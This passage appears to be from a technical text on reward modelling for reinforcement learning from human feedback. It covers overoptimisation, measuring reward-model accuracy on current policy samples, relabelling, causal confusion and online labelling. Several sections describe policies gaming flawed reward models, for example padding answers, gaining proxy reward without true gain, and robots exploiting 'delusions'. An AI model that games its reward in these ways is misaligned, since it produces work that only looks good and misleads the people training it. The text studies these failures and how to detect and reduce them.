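*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the fall to reward models that are too simple to be accurate on every response, so the best fit depends on which responses are labeled. Once the policy changes, the reward model that best fits the first policy's responses is no longer the best fit for the new policy's responses. Even unlimited labels from the first policy and unlimited reinforcement learning may therefore not produce the best policy.

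Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

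### Plateaus, and the value of more labels

A collapse as steep as the one in Montezuma's Revenge may not be typical of current language models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes a test with open models that used two gold reward models from different families to define quality and a judge from another family to check it. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and decision rules before each experiment. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off instead of falling. A plateau does less damage than a collapse but is harder to spot, because the policy's answers are still better than they were before training.

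If the policy outruns its labels, an obvious response is to collect more labels of the same kind. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much that can achieve. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most

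$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among the compared ones, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With $p = 1$, the limit is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37 per cent. Letting the policy move further than about $\ln(pM)$ does not increase true reward and risks over-optimisation.

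Aouad and colleagues then ran a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled $M$ pairs of responses, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. On 128 new prompts, the peak gold reward from best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses was close to linear in $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. A line in $\ln M$ fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), too close to determine which of the two is right. Both mean that the returns from more labels diminish steeply.

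These returns are for labels that all come from one reference model, on pairs chosen without regard to the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive pair selection to future work. They also optimised only by selecting or reweighting responses the reference model had already written, without training a policy, so the optimisation could not reach responses that the reference model hardly ever produces.

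Training against a fixed reward model does not always inflate the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to answer questions using the verdicts of a judge model, calibrated beforehand, as its reward. The experimenters also checked all 25,600 answers in a run against an answer key that the judge never saw. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers and did not drift upward. With a cruder way of reading the judge's verdicts, it was 0.09 to 0.13 below. The run was short and the questions had checkable answers, which gave the policy less opportunity to find responses that only look good.

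### Accuracy under the current policy

Each of these experimenters could compare the predicted reward with a true reward. A developer who relies on people's judgements has only the predicted reward, which rises whether training is going well or badly.

The held-out comparisons from reward-model training are no help. The developer drew them before training began, and the reward model has not changed since, so its accuracy on them is exactly the same number at the last step as at the first. To see a change, someone has to label responses from the policy as it is now. The quantity to estimate is the *pairwise accuracy under the current policy*,

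$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\pi}(\hat r) = \Pr_{x,\; y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r \text{ and the labeller prefer the same response}\big].$$

To test the reward model at a chosen point in training, the developer draws prompts from those used in reinforcement learning and samples two responses to each from the current policy. Labellers who cannot see the reward model's scores pick the better response. The developer excludes ties and counts how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response the labeller picked. For a game or a robot, labellers compare two clips from the current policy's runs instead. A reward model that guessed at random would agree with the labellers 50 per cent of the time, and even a perfect one would agree less than 100 per cent of the time because labellers make mistakes. If they err on one pair in ten, a reward model that is right 80 per cent of the time will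 appear to be right 74 per cent of the time.

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two ordinary answers 80 per cent of the time. When both answers are padded with needless detail, it picks the longer one, which is better only half the time. For simplicity, assume that the policy pads either both of its answers to a prompt or neither. If 2 per cent of the labelled pairs are padded, held-out accuracy is 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 50, or about 79 per cent. Because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, training makes padding more common.

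| Training step | Padded pairs from the policy | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on policy samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 79% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 79% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 79% | 56% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 79% | 51% |

If labellers preferred the shorter of two padded answers, the reward model's accuracy on policy samples would fall below 50 per cent, and the model would push the policy in the wrong direction more often than not.

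The check does not need many labels. With 200 fresh pairs at step 1,000, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, so a fall of 11 points is easy to detect. Reliably detecting a fall of 5 points would take perhaps four times as many pairs.

A reward model can have low accuracy on policy samples without being faulty. As the policy improves, its two answers to a prompt may become equally good, which makes them hard for even a good reward model to rank. Accuracy may also stay high when the reward model has a serious fault. For example, if the policy pads every answer and the reward model overrates them all by the same amount, the error cancels when two padded answers are compared.

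Pairing a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy deals with both problems. If the reward model scores the new response 2 points above the old one on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that labellers will prefer the new response 88 per cent of the time. If they prefer it only 55 per cent of the time, the true difference is about 0.2 points, a tenth of the predicted gain. This calculation assumes that the reward model's scores are on the right scale, which a developer can check on the held-out comparisons. Neither kind of pair shows whether the reward model undervalues good behaviour that the policy has never tried.

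A cheaper check is to compare two reward models, which requires no new labels. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book, describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. If two such models diverge, something is wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is, because they may share the same systematic errors.

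### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a public benchmark's fixed set of responses. RewardBench, the first such benchmark, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared RewardBench scores with the results of actual training and found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies.

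*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new prompts written by people. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of finished language models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and Malik and colleagues report that the scores correlate highly with performance in use, so it is a better tool for shortlisting reward models. But a benchmark gives a reward model one score, whichever policy it will train and however long the training lasts. In the padding example, a single reward model's accuracy ranged from 79 to 51 per cent, while its benchmark score would have stayed the same.

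Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses does not guarantee a useful training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains this by *reward variance*, the amount by which the scores differ among the responses a policy is likely to give. Take a policy that gives answer A with probability $q$ and answer B otherwise. The slope of its expected reward, with respect to the log-odds of choosing A, is

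$$q(1-q)\,(\hat r_A - \hat r_B).$$

With $q = 0.5$, a reward model that scores the answers 1 and 0 gives a slope of 0.25. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them just as accurately but gives a slope of 0.0025, so the policy learns a hundred times more slowly. The paper tests this case with a reward model that squeezes the gold reward's scores together without changing any ranking, so it has perfect accuracy and low variance. The paper also measures each reward model's accuracy on two sets of responses, one from the initial policy and one from a public data set.

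Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix the two-answer example, but not a reward model that separates answers widely on easy prompts and barely at all on hard ones, because the same multiplier applies to both. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one policy and give another very little to learn from. An accurate reward can also lack variance because the answers are equally good or bad. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers sampled for the same question were all correct or all wrong, so even a perfect judge would give every answer in those groups the same score.

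### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

A benchmark can test for distribution shift directly if its responses come from a different source than the training labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* for reward models trained in a *weak-to-strong* setting, in which a small model stands in for people who cannot fully judge a more capable one. They trained the small model on half of a preference data set with its original labels, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on those new labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on original labels. They used three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The small models were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 8 billion.

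On new examples from the data set they had trained on, the larger models were on average only 1.01 percentage points less accurate than the comparison models, but on other data sets of the same category the gap was 6.37 points. A developer who tested only on new examples from the training data set would have concluded that the weak labels had barely reduced accuracy.

The weak labels were not the main problem on the other data sets either. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of the 6.37 points to them. The other 5.2 points remained with the original labels, so better judgements of the same examples would have left most of the gap in place. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model during training if its internal representations of the responses drift far from the pretrained model's. With ANCHOR, the gap on familiar data fell to −0.11 points, meaning the reward models did slightly better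 than the comparison models, but the gap on unfamiliar data fell only to 5.45. One Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on the HelpSteer3 data set beat its small labeller by 0.33 points on that data set and by 4.69 on another, but fell 2.61 points short on a third.

The data sets differ in their prompts, response style and instructions to labellers, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences. The responses were also fixed in advance, so except in a small test where the reward models chose the best of four, they were not selected for high predicted reward. Training a policy against the reward models would favour responses that they overestimate, so the policy could well do worse than these gaps suggest.

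## Why can the behaviour data come from other states?

A developer can collect labels and trajectories from different states and combine them afterwards, because labels show which states are good or bad, while trajectories show where actions lead. If someone marks a photograph of a wet floor as bad, the judgement applies to the wet floor however the camera got there. A recording of a robot that turns left and ends up on the wet floor is evidence of where turning left leads, whether or not wet floors are bad. People can judge a few thousand clips, but a policy may need millions of transitions to learn how to act, so a policy trained only on judged trajectories would have very little to learn from.

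### A reward term and a transition term

Suppose the developer has a reward model $\hat r$ and also a learned model of the environment, $\hat P$, which predicts the next state. The true reward and transition probabilities are $r$ and $P$. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ now stand for the return that the two models together predict for a policy $\pi$, and $\hat V(s)$ for the return they predict from state $s$ onwards. Then

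$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\underbrace{r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V(s')\big)}_{\text{transition error}}\Big].$$

We can derive this by writing the return from a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, once for the real environment and once for the models, and subtracting one equation from the other. The gap at one state equals the two errors in the brackets plus $\gamma$ times the gap at the next state. Repeatedly substituting for the next state's gap adds up the discounted errors along the policy's path. The result is a form of the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002.

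Both errors at a state count in proportion to how often the policy visits that state in the real environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead weights transition errors by how often the policy visits each state in the learned model, which a developer can estimate by simulation.

Different data sets limit the two errors. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta(s,a)$ be the share of probability that $\hat P$ puts on the wrong next states. Call the labelling distribution $\mu$, as before, and the distribution of the behaviour data $\nu$. Applying the change of measure to each term separately gives

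$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(C_\mu(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu|\hat r-r|+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,C_\nu(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[\delta]\Big),$$

where $C_\mu$ and $C_\nu$ are the largest ratios of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$ and to $\nu$. The bound contains no ratio between $\mu$ and $\nu$, so the labelled states and the behaviour data need not resemble each other. Each still has to cover the states the policy visits. For the racing car that ended up on the grass, the log of learner drivers has a coefficient of about 1.2 (37 per cent of the policy's time against 30 per cent of the log), while the clips of careful drivers have an infinite one.

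The transition term has an extra factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A wrong reward adds error on each visit, but a wrong transition can make the predicted states wrong for the rest of the run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors. This comparison assumes errors of the same size, but a reward model with no labels in the states the policy visits may have very large errors.

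The classic bound also exaggerates the effect of transition errors. If the environment model gets 2 per cent of the probability wrong at every step, the transition term comes to 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that the classic argument soon counts more than the whole probability as wrong, and avoids this by tracking the drift at each step. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of sending the prediction astray for good, the gap is at most 66. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies a capped bound of this kind to agents that do machine-learning work, with a final score between 0 and 1. The error in an action's predicted value is at most

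$$\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}+\min\{1,\;H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\},$$

where $H$ is the number of simulated steps. A simulation error of 0.01 per step over 20 steps adds up to 0.2, but the error in evaluating the outcome enters only once.

Many methods train a value function or a policy directly on recorded transitions, without an explicit $\hat P$. They still have to learn from those transitions what each action leads to, so they need coverage for much the same reason. A language model that writes a single answer has no transition error, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. Transition error returns when the model calls a tool or waits for a user's reply.

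### A robot and a spill

For example, a household robot might have to carry a cup from the kitchen to a table. It gets a reward of 10 for delivering the cup and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. The direct route takes 4 steps and a detour takes 6, so on a dry floor the direct route returns 6 and the detour returns 4. Today there is a spill on the direct route. The robot loses another 5 if it drives through the spill, because its wheels spread it around the house, so the direct route's true return is only 1.

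Suppose a reward model was trained without labels on spills and scores them like ordinary floor. Suppose also that an environment model was trained without recordings of robots entering spills and predicts dry floor after every move forward.

| | Recordings include moves into spills | Recordings do not include them |
|---|---|---|
| Labels mark spills as bad | Predicts 1 for the direct route, takes the detour and earns 4 | Predicts dry floor and a return of 6, drives into the spill and earns 1 |
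| No labels on spills | Predicts the spill but scores it as floor, drives through and earns 1 | Predicts dry floor and a return of 6, drives into the spill and earns 1 |

With labels but no recordings, the reward model would score the spill correctly, but the planner would never use that score because it predicts only dry states. The whole error of 5 is then in the transition term. If there are recordings but no labels, the planner predicts exactly where the robot will go, but the reward model scores the spill wrongly, so the error of 5 is in the reward term. More recordings would make the robot drive through the spill more reliably without correcting that score.

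When both kinds of data are missing, adding only one of them leaves the return at 1. A developer who adds labels on spills and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that those labels are useless. The same is true of trajectories.

The labels and the recordings can come from separate sources. People could label photographs of spills taken by hand, and the recordings could come from a robot vacuum cleaner of the same build moving at random. The three failures also depend on the guesses we assumed the reward model would make. A reward model trained on other kinds of mess might score a spill as bad even if no spills were labelled.

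### How much of each kind of data

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound in which the two data sets appear side by side. A fixed set of trajectories trains an environment model, people compare pairs of trajectories to train a reward model, and the algorithm then chooses a policy by its worst plausible return under both. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of the order of

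$$\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions, $N_p$ the number of comparisons, and $C_T$ and $C_R$ measure how well the data cover the best policy. Coverage of the policy obtained drops out because the algorithm marks down anything uncertain, which guards against overestimates. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the second term and leaves the first as it was. In the closely related analysis of *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the compared trajectories also have to supply the information about transitions, so the coefficient for transitions depends on them too.

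Good behaviour data can still reduce the number of labels needed. In Pace and colleagues' method, people compare simulated trajectories. The bound on the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the regret the developer can accept and $\epsilon_T$ is the regret due to the behaviour data alone. With an acceptable regret of 20, raising $\epsilon_T$ from 10 to 15 quadruples the number, and at 20 the bound cannot guarantee success with any number of comparisons. In a small test environment, the method needed many more comparisons when given fewer behaviour trajectories. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) presents REGIME, a method that similarly separates exploration from labelling. It explores before collecting any labels and, given an accurate enough environment model,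 needs a number of labels that depends only on the complexity of the reward.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, asked how to divide a budget between transition samples and reward samples. They first measured how quickly each error falls by training networks to copy two others with random weights, which served as the environment. One produced the next state and the other the reward. With $N$ samples, the reward error fell in proportion to $N^{-0.96}$ and the transition error in proportion to $N^{-0.11}$, so ten times as many samples cut the reward error by 89 per cent but the transition error by only 22 per cent. This may be because a reward is a single number and a next state has many dimensions. The experiment used exact rewards rather than human comparisons, and its held-out samples did not come from a policy trained to exploit the reward model,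 so additional labels will probably reduce the reward error less in practice.

At the best split, the last pound spent on transitions reduces the bound by as much as the last pound spent on rewards. Suppose the developer buys $n_P$ transitions and $n_r$ rewards, and the errors fall as $n_P^{-\alpha}$ and $n_r^{-\beta}$. Then

$$\frac{n_P}{n_r}=k\,\frac{\alpha\,e_P/c_P}{\beta\,e_r/c_r},$$

where $c_P$ and $c_r$ are the costs per sample, $e_P$ and $e_r$ are the remaining errors, and $k$ is the harm from a unit of transition error relative to a unit of reward error. Dearer labels or a longer horizon shift the budget towards transitions. The formula is hard to use for an actual number, because $k$ is hard to find. When Timor and colleagues calculated it from worst-case constants, the predicted ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high on one of their benchmarks.

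### Relabelling

*Relabelling* puts the separation to work. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formal version, with one set of states, actions and rewards and another of states and actions alone. A reward function estimated from labels fills in the missing rewards. A developer with a store of trajectories can proceed as follows:

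1. Choose a small part of the store and have people judge it.
2. Train a reward model on their judgements.
3. Run the reward model on every transition in the store and attach its prediction as the reward.
4. Train a policy on the whole store by off-policy or offline reinforcement learning.
5. When new labels arrive, retrain the reward model and return to step 3.

Step 3 takes computing time but no human time, and the same stored trajectories can be reused for another task with a different reward model. The unlabelled trajectories can also be synthetic. *LEASE* (2024) generates them by running the current policy in a learned environment model, because human comparisons cost much more than generated trajectories.

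Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used relabelling on a real robot arm in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. They stored more than 400 hours of video, together with the robot's actions. The recordings came from human operators, trained policies and a script that moved the gripper to random places. To define a task, people watched recorded episodes and drew a curve of the robot's progress, from 0 to 1. This *reward sketching* let one person annotate hundreds of frames a minute. Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but not on the overall scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to rank frames from the same episode, and added a second objective that separated successful frames from unsuccessful ones.

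| Task | Sketched episodes | Episodes in the data set | Share sketched | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green object | 894 | 37,900 | 2.4% | 80% |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 37,900 | 3.2% | 60% |
| Lift a cloth | 585 | 36,500 | 1.6% | 74% |

The success rates for lifting and stacking apply to familiar shapes. With green objects the robot had never seen, the rates were 50 per cent for lifting and 40 per cent for stacking.

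Cabi and colleagues then kept the reward function fixed and changed only the behaviour data. A policy trained only on lifting episodes failed every lifting test. One trained only on stacking episodes succeeded in 10 per cent of tests in one of three conditions and in none in the other two. These episodes were closer to the desired behaviour than the rest of the store, but that was not enough, probably because such data contain too little evidence about what bad actions lead to. However, there were only 8,500 lifting episodes, and Cabi and colleagues report no test of a mixed set of that size, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

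Removing the random script's recordings cut success with unseen objects from 50 to 20 per cent for lifting and from 40 to 30 per cent for stacking. Each condition had ten starting positions, so the drops amount to about three trials for lifting and one for stacking. The evidence that random data helps is therefore much weaker than the evidence against using task data alone.

*PEBBLE* (2021) relabels past experience while the policy is still learning, recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Otherwise, each transition in the replay buffer, the learner's store of past transitions, would keep the reward predicted when the learner added it. If an early reward model gave +1 to a move onto the grass and new labels later changed the prediction to −1, the learner would still train towards the grass. Relabelling greatly reduced the amount of experience and feedback PEBBLE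 needed. Before the first query, its agent also explores varied states without any reward, so that labellers have more informative clips to compare. Relabelling leaves the buffer full of old states, and hybrid experience replay partly offsets this by drawing some of each training batch from the policy's recent trajectories.

### New behaviour, and rewards that hardly matter

A policy trained on relabelled data can learn behaviour that no recording contains. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. A person compared short segments and preferred those that fitted an anticlockwise orbit. No recording contained a complete orbit, yet the trained policy circled the maze repeatedly. Offline reinforcement learning can join segments from different recordings.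 If one recording leads from A to B and another from B to a rewarded state, the second raises the value of B, which in turn raises the value of moving from A to B.

Shin and colleagues also found that on many standard offline benchmarks used to test such methods, replacing every reward with zero or another constant gave a policy about as good as the true rewards did, or better. Performance depended mainly on the quality of the recorded behaviour, so a high score on such a benchmark is not evidence that relabelling produced correct rewards. To measure what the reward model contributes, a developer can repeat the training with a constant reward and compare the results.

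Zero rewards can also be a sensible choice. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that it often worked well to keep the rewards on labelled data and give every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, without training a reward model. To see how this can work, suppose a labelled state has a value of 1 and an unlabelled recording shows how to reach it from three steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first state of the recording gets a value of 0.97, although every reward along the way is zero.

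Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero introduces bias wherever the true reward is different. If the rewarded state appears equally often with and without its label, its average reward drops from 1 to 0.5. Yu and colleagues describe a trade-off between this bias, the amount of data and distribution shift, and they reduce the bias by reweighting the data. Zero is a cautious guess only when no reward is negative. For a spill with a reward of −5, it would be an overestimate.

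### Behaviour states far from any label

Relabelling gives every stored transition a predicted reward, which may be wrong for transitions unlike any that people have judged. A varied store increases this risk, because the learner can use it to learn how to reach many more states where the reward model may be wrong. Early policies in Cabi and colleagues' work exploited "delusions", their term for high predicted rewards on undesired behaviour. Annotators sketched rewards for some of the episodes in which a delusion appeared, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Each task typically took two or three such rounds. Annotators also sketched rewards for episodes from earlier tasks, so that the labels covered more of the store.

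When no further labels are available, a developer can lower rewards that look unreliable. Pace and colleagues train several reward models and several environment models on different resamplings of their data, and then optimise

$$\bar r-w_r D_r-w_P D_P$$

at each state and action. Here $\bar r$ is the reward models' mean prediction, $D_r$ is the largest disagreement between them, $D_P$ is the same for environment models, scaled by the largest possible reward, and the weights $w_r$ and $w_P$ set the degree of caution. If three reward models score the spill at −1, −2 and −6, the mean is −3 and the disagreement is 5. With $w_r$ at 1 and no penalty for transitions, the penalised reward is −8. But if all three models have seen only dry floor and score the spill as dry floor, there is no disagreement and no penalty. The method also steers the robot away from good states that happen to lack labels.

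### Accurate rewards with unknown consequences

The robot with labels but no recordings of spills had a good reward model and still drove into the spill. Labels cannot guard against this. *SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the mismatch between training and reality to *model bias*, where the environment model gives next states the wrong probabilities, and *policy shift*, where the recorded policy chose different actions from the one in training. Both errors multiply from step to step along a trajectory. If the environment model gives each correct next state 95 per cent of its true probability, a 50-step trajectory gets 8 per cent of its true weight.

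The direct remedy is to collect more recordings, which nobody has to judge. When that isn't possible, the usual safeguard is to penalise uncertain transitions. Luo and colleagues describe two earlier methods that do this. MOPO lowers rewards according to how uncertain the environment model's predictions are, and MOReL lowers them in unexplored regions. When Pace and colleagues left pessimism out of the final policy in their small test environment, the policy performed worse. In the spill example, a penalty of more than 2 on the unrecorded move would make the robot take the detour, but it would also make the robot avoid a dry shortcut that no recording covers.

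### A reward model that recognises the source of its data

Labelled examples often come from several sources of unequal quality, such as human operators and random scripts. A reward model can then predict many labels by recognising the source. Suppose 80 per cent of labelled pairs compare an operator's clip with a script's, and the operator's clip is better in 95 per cent of those. A model that just picks the clip with the smoother, more human motion, and guesses when both clips have the same source, will be right on 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 per cent of held-out pairs. When it relabels the stored data, it will give high rewards to anything an operator did, including work on other tasks and failed attempts. About 15 per cent of the human demonstrations in Cabi and colleagues' data set ended in failure.

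This would be a case of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in reward learning "reward confusion". In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks. Their experiments show how badly an accidental regularity in the recordings can mislead a reward model, though they did not test whether the model recognised the source of the data. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of the resulting trajectories, and trained policies on the learned reward.

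| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower *signed* difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Under the learned reward, the resulting policy scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124, so the failure came from the reward model rather than from poor optimisation.

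Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with the feeding task, because the reward model needs the misleading input, the spoon's position. They also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the reward model's training data. Performance got even worse, because the penalty relied on a learned discriminator, which the policy could also exploit.

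To stop a reward model from relying on the source, a developer can ask for comparisons within each source and include successes and failures from all of them. Cabi and colleagues' ranking objective has this effect because it compares frames from the same episode, so features that stay constant throughout the episode cannot help to rank them. Those features could still help with their second objective, which separates success from failure across episodes. The developer should also measure accuracy on same-source pairs alone, which in the example above would be 50 per cent instead of 86. However, this test could have missed the feeding robot's fault if every source approached the mouth from the front. To find it, someone would have had to label clips with the spoon behind the patient's head.

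## Should labelling follow the policy as it learns?

The feeding robot's reward model was wrong about a place that nobody had thought to label, and the policy learned to go there. Labellers watching clips of the policy during training would have seen the spoon go past the mouth and could have marked those clips down, without having to guess in advance where the reward model was weak. This is the main reason to collect labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did in their normal runs, instead of all at the start.

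### The loop

A developer who labels online repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and save its trajectories.
2. Draw pairs of clips, or pairs of responses, from those trajectories.
3. Ask labellers which of each pair is better, and add the answers to the labels already collected.
4. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged set.
5. If the learner keeps a store of old experience, recalculate the rewards in it.
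6. Train the policy on the new rewards for a while, then go back to step 1.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "online training" for labelling that follows the policy as it learns. It notes that most implementations for language models are still offline, meaning that the developers collect preferences only once, from fixed policies.

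The loop works by keeping the coverage coefficient small. If the labels come from the current policy's trajectories, the labelling and visitation distributions are the same (ignoring discounting), so the coefficient is 1 and the error on labelled states is the error on visited states. The next update changes the policy, so the labels are always slightly out of date, but a modest update raises the coefficient only modestly. Suppose the racing car spends 1 per cent of its time on grass, the reward model overrates grass, and the share doubles between one round of labels and the next. Fresh labels in each round keep the coefficient at about 2, whereas with only the first round's labels it would reach 32 after five doublings. With fresh labels, the share would probably stop rising well before that, because the labellers would see more grass in every round and mark it down.

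Keeping the old labels has little downside. If the developer pools $K$ rounds of equal size, at least $1/K$ of the pool comes from the latest policy, so that policy's coefficient is at most $K$. The pool also has $K$ times as many labels as a single round, and it covers what the earlier policies did. Without the old labels, the reward model's low score for grass could drift back up once the car stopped driving there.

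### Queries about things the policy no longer does

Many methods for simulated robots collect labels as the policy learns, but choose which clips to label from a large store of past experience. A common rule is to train several reward models and label the clips on which they disagree most. At least one of the models must be wrong about such a clip, so a label should help correct it. Yet in experiments, these queries often did little better than random ones.

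*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers the explanation that the clips causing the most disagreement often show behaviour in states the current policy doesn't visit. Labelling one of them may improve the reward model's average accuracy over all states without helping the policy.

Hu and colleagues first showed the benefit of querying recent trajectories in a toy problem, where a point has to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one and the labeller answers only eight queries in total. Both random selection and selection by disagreement typically picked clips from places the current policy did not visit. When the queries came from recent trajectories, the policy learned much faster. Hu and colleagues then measured, on three tasks with simulated walking and running robots, how likely the current policy was to take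 the actions in the queried clips. For PEBBLE, which selects by disagreement, the likelihood was low. Drawing PEBBLE's queries from recent trajectories, with no other change, raised the likelihood substantially and considerably improved performance on all three tasks.

A short bound gives the intuition. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's mean error under the current policy's visitation distribution, and $\alpha$ the mean error there of the value function, compared with the values that the learned reward really implies. Then the estimated values differ from the true ones, on average over the same distribution, by at most

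$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

Errors anywhere else do not appear. (The derivation treats the visitation distribution as unchanged by one more step of the policy, which is true of a long-run average but not of a discounted count.)

To reduce $\epsilon$, the paper's method, QPA, draws queries at random from the 10 most recent trajectories, whereas PEBBLE's query store holds 100. To reduce $\alpha$, it uses *hybrid experience replay*, which takes half of each batch for training the value function from those recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. QPA also cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each labelled pair, which gives the reward model more examples without requiring more labels.

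Hu and colleagues tested the full method on six locomotion tasks and three manipulation tasks, with five runs of each. The table gives the average final score under the true reward for locomotion and the success rate for manipulation.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
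| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The locomotion results are persuasive. On the walking task, QPA scored 672 with 60 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. The manipulation results are weak evidence. QPA's gains were 5 to 7 points, while PEBBLE's success rate had a standard deviation of about 40 points between runs. QPA also drew its queries on these tasks from the last 30 or 60 trajectories instead of the last 10.

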